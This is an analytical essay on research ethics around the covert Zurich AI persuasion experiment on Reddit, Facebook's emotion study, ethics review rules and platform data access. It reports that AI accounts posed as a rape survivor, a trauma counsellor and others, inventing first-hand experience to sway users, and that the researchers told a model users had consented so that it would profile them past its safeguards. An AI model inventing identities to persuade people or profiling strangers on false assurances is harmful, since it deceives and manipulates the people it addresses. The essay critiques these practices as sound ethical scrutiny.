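The comparison was also uneven because the AI wrote 16 drafts and posted the best, while most people write one comment on their phone. Munger considers the comparison with the top 1% of members "completely meaningless" for this reason. That is a little harsh, since members with 30 or more deltas presumably make an effort. But they also choose which discussions to join, and few are likely to invent a new identity for each one.

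The conclusion that AI can argue better than most people may still be true. In *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (The Atlantic, 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney said that it fits the results of laboratory experiments. But the Reddit experiment was supposed to show how well AI persuades people in ordinary life, which laboratories couldn't, and it is weak evidence on that question. It is also a poor guide to covert persuasion elsewhere, because people post on r/changemyview to hear the other side. In a later field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that secretly argued against its users' opinions shifted those opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations.

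### What personalisation added

Personalised replies succeeded 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%. With about 160 posts in each group, the difference is roughly two deltas, which could easily be due to chance. The true effect of personalisation could plausibly range from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 9 or 10.

A study this size was unlikely to detect a modest effect. It could reliably have detected an effect of personalisation only if personalisation had raised the success rate from 17% to about 30%. The researchers would have needed about 16,000 surviving posts in each group to detect a real difference of 1.2 percentage points.

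The researchers learned almost nothing from the most intrusive part of the experiment. To personalise replies, the system guessed strangers' ethnicity and politics from their history on the site. The researchers could have left this out without weakening their main finding. A calculation before the study began would have shown that they were likely to invade people's privacy for an inconclusive answer.

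The results for the community-style replies are also hard to interpret. These replies did about half as well as the generic ones, although their model had trained on comments that had changed people's minds. That model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the other replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. The difference in performance could therefore come from the extra training or from the choice of models, and the experiment's design can't separate the two.

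### The false identities

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*, looking for two uses of identity. *Targeting* is when the AI refers to characteristics of the person it is replying to, such as their religion or job. *Adoption* is when the AI claims an identity of its own, such as being a veteran or an immigrant.

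| | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 707 | 46.1% |
| Adoption | 657 | 42.9% |
| Either or both | 1,030 | 67.2% |

A language model assigned the labels, and the two researchers found no systematic errors when they reviewed 100 of its decisions about identity. The figure for targeting still looks too high as a measure of personal tailoring. One of their examples of targeting is a comment on the idea that teenagers seek mental health diagnoses because it is fashionable. That comment is about teenagers in general, not the author of the post.

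The figure for adoption is more damaging because every such claim was false. In a separate count, 64.7% of comments appealed to first-hand experience. A language model has no such experience, so if that count is right, those comments offered people evidence that didn't exist.

The personalised condition probably doesn't account for all the invented identities, though The Decoder suggested they were part of it. If a third of the comments were personalised, some of the 42.9% that adopted an identity must have come from the other two groups. The archive doesn't show which group each comment belonged to, so nobody can use it to check. Willison's objection depends on whether comments with a false identity won more deltas than those without one. Jaidka and Ahmed's study doesn't show this because they analysed only the text of the comments.

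They did find that the AI cited outside sources and personal experience far more often than people on the forum usually do, and that it disagreed more often, in 93.3% of comments. They took the human figures from earlier studies rather than from replies to the same posts. The forum also requires direct replies to a post to disagree with it, so the AI's high rate of disagreement is probably due more to the rules than to its being an AI.

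### Why the counts differ

Reports differ on the experiment's size, mostly because their figures cover different sets of accounts. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had *shadow-banned* 21 of them, so they could still post but nobody else could see their posts. The figure of 13 in some reports refers to the accounts that were left. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used contains comments from 33 accounts, so it must include many of the banned ones, and perhaps one account never posted.

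The comment counts vary in the same way. The abstract's figure of 1,061 is the number of posts that the AI replied to, presumably excluding replies that nobody could see. The archive has 1,532 comments on 1,515 discussions, a few of them in other subreddits. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder counted 1,783. Some comments may have disappeared before the moderators compiled the archive, but no source fully reconciles these totals.

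The shadow bans also weaken one of the researchers' conclusions. They wrote that users had never raised concerns that their comments might be AI-generated, and took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit had caught most of their accounts almost immediately, and the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody noticed the rest. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he had recognised one of the remaining accounts as a bot at the time. He suspected a foreign government was behind it and didn't report the account.

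### What the moderators objected to

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and asked to debrief the community. The moderators filed a complaint with the university instead. On 26 April, the moderators told members about the experiment in a post titled *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

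The moderators' first objection was that nobody had consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and they wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator told Retraction Watch that they gladly helped researchers who approached them first, but that manipulating members was different from observing them.

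People were particularly upset by the identities the AI accounts adopted. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Another posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. A real survivor might have confided in the supposed survivor or taken advice from the supposed counsellor.

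The moderators also objected that the researchers had profiled members and changed their plan without consulting the university's ethics committee again. The researchers had told the committee that they would test arguments based on people's values, but then switched to personalised ones. The moderators saw no need for the experiment, since OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That is only a partial substitute, because the original posters never read the new arguments, so the test can't show whether they would change their minds.

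Munger and The Decoder both quote an instruction in the researchers' plan that told a model the Reddit users had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. According to Munger, the researchers lied to get around the model's built-in safeguards. The researchers haven't explained the instruction publicly, but it's hard to think of another reason to include it. A model that might have refused to profile strangers had no way to check whether they had consented. Any safeguard that depends on what people tell a model about their purpose fails if they lie.

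MacGregor thought the researchers had also misjudged what could be harmed. They had asked whether a comment might traumatise its reader, and decided it probably wouldn't, because people see similar comments online all the time. He wanted them to consider the community as well. Members put effort into answering strangers because they believe the strangers are real and mean what they write. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people stopped believing this.

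Much of that harm came from learning about the experiment rather than from the comments. The researchers are still responsible for it, because they always intended to reveal the experiment, and doing so was bound to damage trust in the forum. They left the volunteers who run the forum to deal with the result.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They considered an "unaware setting" necessary because earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, while a malicious campaign wouldn't warn its targets. Later experiments with consenting participants have cast doubt on that necessity. The researchers also said that their accounts had posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 across the forum.

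The researchers also called the setting ethical because people who post on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views. This reasoning has some merit, because these posters had invited attempts to persuade them, whereas Facebook's users had never agreed to a gloomier feed. An argument's validity also doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

But this defence applies only to arguments, not to invented experiences. If a trauma counsellor tells you what patients go through, you have learned something only if the counsellor and the patients exist. An author who changed their mind because of an invented story now holds an opinion based on a fabrication, which they did not agree to by inviting debate. The researchers could have forbidden invented experiences and kept the rest of the design. The experiment would still have been covert and against the forum's rules, but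 it would have deceived people less. It would also have been better science, without the main doubt about what the AI's success meant.

The appeal to importance has a similar weakness. How easily AI can sway people is an important question, but only a valuable answer could justify deceiving them, and the deleted posts and the human baseline make this answer hard to trust. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in another Swiss canton, said that "bad science is bad ethics" in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

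Several scholars considered the experiment worse than Facebook's. The Atlantic took its headline from Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Casey Fiesler, one of the researchers who had analysed public reactions to the emotion experiment, told the magazine that this one "felt a lot more personal". The Zurich experiment involved far fewer people, but the team addressed them individually and lied about who was speaking, whereas Facebook only withheld posts that real friends had written.

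MacGregor was more forgiving than most other moderators. He thought the researchers meant well and noted that, after coming forward, they readily answered questions and handed over their ethics documents. The moderators kept the researchers' names secret, and he personally removed a death threat from the discussion.

At first the researchers refused to apologise. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that after several days of publicity they offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and promised not to publish the results or use the data again. They wrote that they regretted the discomfort the study might have caused, and maintained that they had acted in good faith. MacGregor thought the apology read as if a communications office had edited it, though he believed part of it was sincere. He still wanted to know whether the data would really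 be deleted, and whether anyone could notify all the people who had talked to the bots.

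## How ethics review works and what it missed

Cornell University's ethics board decided that Facebook's emotion experiment was not its responsibility. A University of Zurich ethics committee examined a plan for the Reddit experiment and had doubts about it, but had no power to stop the researchers.

### The questions in order

The Common Rule covers research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) dates it to 1991 and notes that it hardly changed until a major revision in 2017, which most studies had to follow from January 2019. The current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, amounts to a series of questions:

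1. *Is it research?* It has to aim at generalisable knowledge, which most product tests don't. Journalism, public health surveillance and authorised intelligence or defence operations don't count.
2. *Does it involve human subjects?* It does if the investigator obtains information about living people by interacting with them or intervening, or uses private information whose owner is easy to identify. Changing someone's surroundings for research is an intervention, and a social media feed presumably counts as surroundings.
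3. *Is the institution engaged?* In guidance from 2008, HHS generally considers a university engaged if its employees or agents intervene or interact with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or collect their consent.
4. *Is it exempt?* Exempt categories include most anonymous surveys, observation of public behaviour and even taste tests of wholesome food.
5. *Is the risk minimal?* If the risks are no greater than those of daily life and the study is of a type on an official list, one experienced board member can approve it. Otherwise it goes to the full board, which has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.
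6. *May the board waive consent?* It may, under conditions discussed below.

A study doesn't need a review board's approval if it isn't research, has no human subjects or involves no engaged institution. For studies it does review, a board can demand changes, refuse approval, or suspend a study that departs from the approved plan. University officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected.

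Some of these tests are becoming outdated. Information is identifiable if the investigator can "readily" work out whose it is, which used to exclude most interview transcripts once the names were removed. An AI agent can now identify the people behind many pseudonymous profiles for a few dollars each. Federal agencies must re-examine the definition at least every four years, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators doubt the current one is adequate. A board could reasonably decide that an identity is readily available if anyone can get it for $4, but the rule doesn't require that decision.

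### Harmless experiments and agreed deception

The revised rule added an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which lets researchers run simple experiments on willing adults without full review. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to do lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Researchers must also meet a privacy condition, for example by recording answers without names.

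Participants have to agree beforehand. If the researchers plan to mislead them about what the study involves or its purpose, or to keep them unaware of either, participants must know this and agree to it too.

A committee that advises HHS on research ethics worked through some examples, which HHS (2017) published. The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours within a single day.

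| Invented study | Exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Diners agree to a survey, knowing that some details are hidden, and see either a suggested tip or none | Yes | They accepted the deception, and both tipping policies are common |
| Nursing home residents agree to have music played in their rooms every night for two weeks | No | It is harmless but not brief |
| Researchers change the timing of a pedestrian signal and film people crossing | No | The pedestrians never agreed |
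| Students agree to be deceived, then a fake match on a simulated dating app rejects them | No | Rejection may humiliate them |

The last example is a good one, because it shows that people can agree to be deceived and still get hurt by what follows.

None of the covert experiments described so far would qualify for exemption, since nobody in them agreed to take part. A board has to consider a study that doesn't qualify, but can still approve it. Exempt studies aren't always trivial. For example, reviewers judged a 2026 study of persuasion by a chatbot exempt.

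### Doing without consent

A board can let researchers skip informed consent altogether if it finds and documents that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- any identifiable information they use has to be in identifiable form;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects will receive more information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

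A lot depends on "practicably", which the rule doesn't define. Researchers can nearly always argue that they need a waiver because people behave more naturally when they don't know about a study. That is often true, but the same argument would justify waiving consent for most of psychology. A stricter board would ask whether researchers could answer the same question, if slightly less well, with volunteers who had agreed to some hidden features. That was probably possible for both the Facebook and Reddit studies.

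The condition on rights is also hard to interpret. If people have a right to decide whether to be experimented on, every waiver of consent affects that right. Boards must therefore be using a narrower set of rights, and they can disagree about which rights it includes.

### Cornell and the Facebook experiment

Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule when it ran the emotion experiment, as the journal's editor-in-chief acknowledged in a statement that Retraction Watch reprinted. Facebook was a private company and paid for its own work. The rule could have applied to the study only through Cornell, where Jeffrey Hancock was a professor and Jamie Guillory a doctoral student.

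The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the accounts of everyone involved. According to Cornell, Hancock and Guillory took part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped write the paper, but didn't collect data or have access to users' data. Facebook had run the experiment on its own and Hancock saw only results, so Cornell's review board decided he was not directly engaged in research on people and that it did not need to review the study.

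This is a defensible reading of the rules. The 2008 guidance from HHS treats an institution as engaged if its people manipulate the subjects' environment, and gives "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions" as an example. Adam Kramer, who did that, worked for Facebook. An institution is not engaged if its employees only write a paper about the study.

The published paper, however, credits all three researchers with designing the study. Kramer later wrote that he had designed the experiment himself, and the "initial discussions" could have ranged from casual conversation to deciding which posts to hide. But the guidance doesn't list study design among the activities that make an institution engaged in research, so Cornell might have reached the same answer either way. An academic can therefore help plan a company's experiment on 689,003 people, receive the aggregate results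 and publish them without any ethics board having to consider the people involved.

The journal seems to have misunderstood what Cornell had done. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told one reporter that the researchers had reported approval from their university's board, and another that the approval was for a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell's board had instead decided that the study needed no review because its researcher was not engaged in the research, so it had not judged the experiment's risks. Fiske had chaired a review board for a decade and didn't think the journal should second-guess another one, which would have been reasonable if Cornell's board had reviewed the experiment.

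If Cornell had decided that it was engaged in the research, the experiment would have needed a waiver of consent, and its supporters would have argued that the risk was minimal. Fiske relayed their reasoning that Facebook filters feeds all the time, so the experiment resembled users' everyday experience. The argument has some merit, but it also means that a company that constantly manipulates its users can make its next experiment look less risky, because manipulation is already part of their daily life.

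The board might still have approved the study, perhaps after telling the researchers to leave out teenagers and inform all participants afterwards. Facebook's voting experiment later in 2012 was approved by a university board, so university boards could review research done with a company.

In Relias Media's *Firestorm erupts over Facebook study's social media manipulation*, Miguel Roig, a psychologist at St. John's University, suggested that when researchers ask to work with existing data, their institution could ask more about how it was collected. HHS could also close much of the gap by counting an institution as engaged in the research when its employees help design an intervention, whoever carries it out. That wouldn't cover experiments a company designs alone, as LinkedIn did, but it would stop academics from handing over the part of a study that most needs review.

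### Zurich's advice

Swissinfo reports that a researcher then employed by the university submitted the plan to the Zurich committee in April 2024 as one of four studies. The overall project examined whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions, according to a university statement quoted by Ho (2025) in The Washington Post. Only one of the studies used chatbots.

In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers then broke the forum's rules and told nobody until they had finished. The university also said that the committee's assessments are only recommendations and that researchers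 are responsible for their own projects.

Swiss law helps explain the committee's weakness. According to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the country's law on human research covers projects that seek general knowledge about diseases or the human body. Whether the law applies depends on a project's aim, not its methods. A study that takes saliva samples normally falls under the law, while one that tries to change strangers' political opinions presumably doesn't, even though most people would mind the second more.

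The committee may also have underestimated the risk. After the moderators complained, it replied that the project yielded important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal, Retraction Watch reports. It added that it had no authority to block publication. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, thought posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025).

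But Hurst also admitted that a committee might not have foreseen that persona, which is a fair point in Zurich's defence. The researchers, however, changed their plan without going back to the committee. Under the US rule, researchers must report proposed changes promptly and wait for approval before making them, unless a subject is in immediate danger. A board can suspend a study if the researchers break this rule.

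### Whose experiment was it?

Even a binding decision might not have stopped the Reddit experiment. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. It said that none of its researchers or students worked on the project while it ran, and that the research team was therefore responsible.

This is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning to the principal investigator, which a university media officer confirmed to Retraction Watch. It would be strange to warn someone who had no connection to the university. Perhaps the principal investigator and the researcher who left are different people, but outsiders can't tell because the team is anonymous.

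The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users but didn't know whether to investigate the university, the faculty or individual researchers, because it was unclear which of them had run the study.

If the university's account is right, its committee reviewed a study that nobody under its authority carried out. An American university could make a similar argument. HHS counts anyone who acts on an institution's behalf as its agent, including students and unpaid volunteers, but not a former employee who acts independently. A simple remedy would be to end approval when the responsible researcher leaves, so that the next employer's committee has to review the project. This would still leave out researchers with no next employer, like the student who published the OkCupid data in his spare time.

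In April 2025, the University of Zurich promised to investigate the incident in detail, adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments. It doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation. Its faculty of arts and social sciences still relies heavily on researchers' own judgment. The person responsible for a study fills in a self-assessment form, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), and then decides whether to apply to the ethics committee. This saves time when a study is harmless, but it offers less protection when a team has already decided that its question is important enough to break a community's rules.

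### Harms the rules leave out

A US ethics board that follows the rules can still miss the main harm of a study about people's private traits. Research on existing records is exempt if the information is publicly available, even if it identifies people. This exemption makes sense for a historian reading old newspapers, but it works badly when a researcher can use thousands of harmless public facts to infer something a person never disclosed.

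Since the revision, the definition of a human subject has also included people about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information. This may not cover using a model to guess someone's sexual orientation from their public posts, because the rule describes private information as things people did or disclosed while expecting privacy, and a guess is neither. A cautious board could treat the guess as private anyway, but a researcher who wanted to avoid review would have a decent argument that it isn't.

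The eCFR text excludes harm to society more clearly. Boards weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge, but they should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks.

Suppose 2,000 consenting adults rate messages to help train a model to change people's minds about vaccines. The risk to each of them is negligible, so the study is easy to approve. If someone later uses the model on 100 million people and talks 0.1% of them out of a vaccination, that affects 100,000 people whom the board was not supposed to consider. A trained model is arguably a tool rather than knowledge, but a board would have to stretch its remit to act on that distinction.

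One reason for the exclusion is that a board that could reject research because of its possible effects on policy could also reject it for political reasons. Studies of policing, immigration or the effects of divorce might each upset at least one member of a five-person committee. Members would also struggle to predict what others will do with a finding in ten years. Still, the rule is lopsided, because it lets boards count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit but leaves out the damage that people could do with it.

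The approval criteria also miss harm to communities, but for a different reason. The experiment on r/changemyview itself damaged trust there, so the exclusion of long-range effects doesn't apply. But the criteria concern risks to *subjects*, and that term covers neither the forum nor a member who wasn't in the experiment but no longer believes that the strangers there are real. The rule does mention such people in one place, where it requires institutions to report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but by then the harm may already have happened.

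### Review inside companies

Facebook responded to the criticism by building its own review process. Kramer wrote in 2014 that he and his colleagues were improving their internal practices. That October, the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced a panel of senior staff from areas such as research, engineering, law and privacy, and closer scrutiny of studies on personal subjects such as emotions. In a 2016 law journal article, two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described a system in which a manager first decides whether a proposal needs further review, and a standing group of employees considers those that do.

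Internal company review is better than nothing, and may be better than a university board at spotting technical problems. But the reviewers work for the company whose product they are reviewing. They can stop a study only if their bosses let them, and outsiders have no good way to know whether that happens. Someone also has to decide which tests count as research. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering was a product change, though it reached far more people than Facebook's emotion experiment.

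Google DeepMind has a somewhat more independent arrangement. Its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) reviews studies with human participants. In a 2022 paper, Raphael Koster and colleagues at the company described it as run within DeepMind but including, or chaired by, outside academics. Outside academics risk less than employees do by rejecting a study. Researchers report HuBREC's approval in their papers, which suggests that it can withhold approval. But papers mostly cover the studies it allowed, so without a record of refusals and required changes, readers can't tell how strict it is. The company also created the committee voluntarily, so it could presumably narrow the committee's remit.

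A company could make such a board much more credible by publishing the board's decisions, including refusals, and by letting it see large product tests that target mood, beliefs or relationships. The board would not need to review minor design changes, such as the colour of a button.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

The Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University deals with the harms that ordinary boards must leave aside. Researchers who apply to a university AI funding programme write a statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines responds and may ask for changes. The researchers don't get the money until they complete the process.

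In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published results from the first year of the review they had developed, which covered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. Of the researchers surveyed after going through the review, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to do it again.

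These results are encouraging, particularly the second, because academics rarely ask for extra paperwork. They are weaker evidence that the review prevents harm. The researchers were reporting on themselves to colleagues who ran the scheme, and an influence on the design could mean anything from dropping a dangerous experiment to adding a paragraph. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had skipped the review.

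The panel is separate from the project team but belongs to the same university, so it is about as independent as a normal review board. It can delay a project by holding up the grant, which gives it influence without a new law, but it can't stop someone who has other funding. It would not have covered a Facebook employee who never applied to Stanford for a grant, and it would have taken a funder with the same condition to subject the Zurich team to a similar review.

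### Asking the community

Hurst began looking at the Reddit study with four conditions for doing research without consent. The risk must be low, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Participants must also be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data.

Hurst then added a separate requirement, that researchers get consent from the community's authority. The rule originally concerned rural communities, but Hurst compared Reddit's moderators to school administrators, whom any researcher would ask before experimenting on the pupils. On this view, researchers need the moderators' permission even with a waiver of individual consent.

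Of all the remedies, requiring researchers to get the moderators' permission would most clearly have stopped the Reddit experiment as it was run, since the moderators said they would have refused. They are independent of the researchers and know their forum much better than a university committee does. They have also helped researchers who asked first, so the requirement wouldn't have prevented all research on the forum.

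Requiring a community's permission for research would cause problems in other cases. Moderators are volunteers whom members usually haven't elected, and some of r/changemyview's four million members might have welcomed the study. If communities could veto all research, a forum that organises harassment could forbid anyone to study it, and a company could refuse studies of its product's harms. A reasonable compromise is to require permission for experiments but not for observation, which is close to the distinction r/changemyview's moderators drew.

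On other platforms, groups such as a Facebook user's friends or a chatbot's users have no official representative for researchers to ask. Researchers could instead describe the plan to a random sample of users and ask whether they would mind being in such a study. This wouldn't amount to consent, because a majority can't consent for someone who objects. But if most of the sample objected, it would be difficult to keep claiming that users accept such experiments as a normal part of the service.

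### The complaint that boards slow harmless research

Many researchers think the present system already does too much. FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, complains that the National Institutes of Health widened its definition of a clinical trial to include much behavioural research. Scientists then had to follow what the federation calls "unworkable registration and reporting requirements". In a report that year, the National Academies called for simpler regulation in several areas, including research on human subjects.

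The 2018 version of the Common Rule was partly meant to reduce this burden. Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist interviewed by Kusterbeck, explains that it expanded the exempt categories and cut the number of studies that need continuing review. For example, studies approved through expedited review generally no longer need annual review.

In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it was considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexibility over very small changes to a study's plan. It acknowledged that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. In *Trump administration plans to ease oversight of research on humans*, Blizovsky (2026) reports that HHS had not published the full wording of the new exemptions by early October. Blizovsky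 also asks what is wrong with the existing shortcuts, since boards can already approve minor changes quickly.

The complaint about delay has a lot of truth and is compatible with the complaint that boards miss serious harm. Researchers who want to play music in a nursing home for two weeks, with the residents' agreement, don't qualify for the exemption, while a company that changes the personality of a chatbot with 500 million users doesn't need a board's approval. Both results occur because the rules depend on who pays for a study, who carries it out and which category it fits, and only partly on how much it could hurt people.

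Wider exemptions would help the nursing home researchers but change nothing for the company. They could be worthwhile if boards spent the time saved on reviewing covert experiments and studies that infer private traits. Flexibility over small changes needs more care, because someone has to decide which changes are small. The Zurich team switched to personalised arguments without writing to the committee again, evidently because it didn't think the change required it.

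## How platforms, journals and regulators responded

Journals, platforms and regulators mostly acted after a study or data leak became public. By then, they could only punish those responsible, deny them the benefits of what they had done, or make it harder to repeat. Some of these measures also made it harder for outsiders to find out what platforms do to their users.

### The emotion paper stays in print

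In July 2014 the journal PNAS attached an "expression of concern" to Facebook's emotion paper. This warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that the rule didn't forbid using data that Facebook had collected as a private company.

Retraction Watch found the notice hard to parse because it seemed to criticise the researchers for something the journal had allowed. While preparing the paper, the researchers had told the journal that Cornell's review board considered the project outside its responsibility. The journal had no clear policy for a study that no independent board had reviewed. A Retraction Watch reader who worked for a commercial review board pointed out that Facebook could have hired such a board. PNAS could have required companies to do the same before it published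 any of their future experiments.

Other readers wanted a retraction. One worried that psychologists would otherwise avoid their own ethical rules by having companies collect data for them. Another suggested that the researchers contact the participants, let them withdraw, and repeat the analysis with those who remained. That was a good idea, and the experiment had enough participants to allow for withdrawals, although people who stay in a study may differ from those who leave.

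The notice cost the researchers some embarrassment but not their publication. It also did nothing for the participants.

### Using results obtained wrongly

According to the University of Lausanne, the moderators of r/changemyview asked the University of Zurich not to publish its team's study and to apologise publicly. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers first argued their work could help communities protect themselves against malicious uses of AI. They later gave up both publication and the data.

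Medical researchers have argued about such cases for decades. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies he considered unethical and argued that journals should not publish improperly obtained data, even if valuable. He compared this to courts excluding evidence that police obtained illegally. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, journals similarly should not accept research that breaks its principles.

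The main argument for refusing to publish unethical studies is deterrence. Academics need publications, so they have less reason to deceive people if they can't publish what they learn. Another argument is that publishing the results uses the subjects a second time without their agreement. The argument for publishing is that the harm has already happened, and suppressing a useful result doesn't undo it. If the result would help others avoid being manipulated, suppressing it could add to the harm.

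The deterrence argument is much stronger for academics than for companies. If PNAS had rejected the emotion paper, its two Cornell researchers would have lost a prestigious publication, but Facebook would have kept the finding and could still have used it to adjust its feed. The company might also have decided to stop publishing.

Keeping results unpublished can also protect a bad study from scrutiny. The Zurich team's claim about how persuasive AI was had already spread through the press. Without the data, outsiders can't check how much the deleted posts and crowded threads contributed to the reported effect.

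It would have been better if the researchers had lost the publication while an independent group checked the data. That group could have deleted the guesses about people's ethnicity and politics, invited members to withdraw, and published only what was needed to test the claim about AI persuasion. Some members would still have objected, and the moderators might have refused, but leaving the claim unchecked doesn't serve the members particularly well either.

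### Platforms cut off researchers

Many researchers used to collect social media data through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program request data from another. In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook sharply restricted its APIs, including those for pages and groups. Kogan's method had already stopped working, but the restrictions reduced the risk of other leaks. They also hindered researchers who had only been studying public political pages.

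Other platforms later also restricted researchers' access to data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023 and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its CrowdTangle transparency tool the next year. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) adds that X charges high fees for access and that TikTok's research API is incomplete and full of bugs.

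Privacy is a good reason to limit some kinds of access to platform data, but it can't explain all the restrictions. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who observed that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to paying customers. Fees are much more likely to exclude a doctoral student than a political consultancy.

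### Social Science One and the missing half

Facebook also tried a more controlled way of sharing data. Social Science One, announced in April 2018 by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, was meant to let academics study Facebook's data without giving the company a veto over their findings. Independent academics would choose the projects, and charitable foundations would pay for them.

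It took almost two years to release the main dataset, which described how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web links. Facebook protected users with *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. The noise barely affects the figures for a link that millions of people saw, but it can make the figures for a small group unreliable.

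A much worse problem came to light in September 2021, after Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published. The US figures left out people whose political leanings Facebook couldn't determine, about half of its American users. Facebook apologised and said it would correct the error.

An invented example shows how much it could matter if a dataset included only politically engaged users. Suppose 600 of these users view a news story and 400 view a recipe, while 100 other users view the news story and 900 view the recipe. The news story would look 50% more popular in the dataset, but across all users the recipe has more views, 1,300 to 700.

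The privacy protection worked as intended, but it also kept researchers from inspecting individual records and noticing who was missing. Giglietto found the error only because there was another source to compare with. By then, researchers had spent months on studies they might have to redo.

### Volunteers who shared their advertisements

Researchers can ask a platform's users for data instead of asking the platform. New York University's Ad Observatory offered a browser extension that copied the advertisements its volunteers saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why each person saw them. Facebook's public library of political advertisements revealed much less about how advertisers chose their audiences.

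Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project. This also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and the ad library's data. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy in line with an FTC order. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

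The ban protected very little private information, and it made it harder for outsiders to check Facebook's political advertising. Facebook's worry was reasonable in principle, since Cambridge Analytica had also obtained data through people who agreed to share it. But Kogan's app collected information about users' friends, while this extension collected ads, which advertisers pay to show to strangers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends.

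### Reddit after the experiment

Reddit had a much stronger complaint in the Zurich case. It banned the researchers' accounts, removed their AI-generated content, and announced that it was sending "formal legal demands" to the university and the team. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, told users the experiment had broken Reddit's user agreement, 404 Media reports.

There seems to be no public report of a lawsuit or settlement, and neither side appears to have explained how the dispute ended. The researchers apologised and gave up their data, which was most of what the moderators had wanted. It is unclear how much the legal threat influenced them, since the university said the researchers had made the decision about publication themselves.

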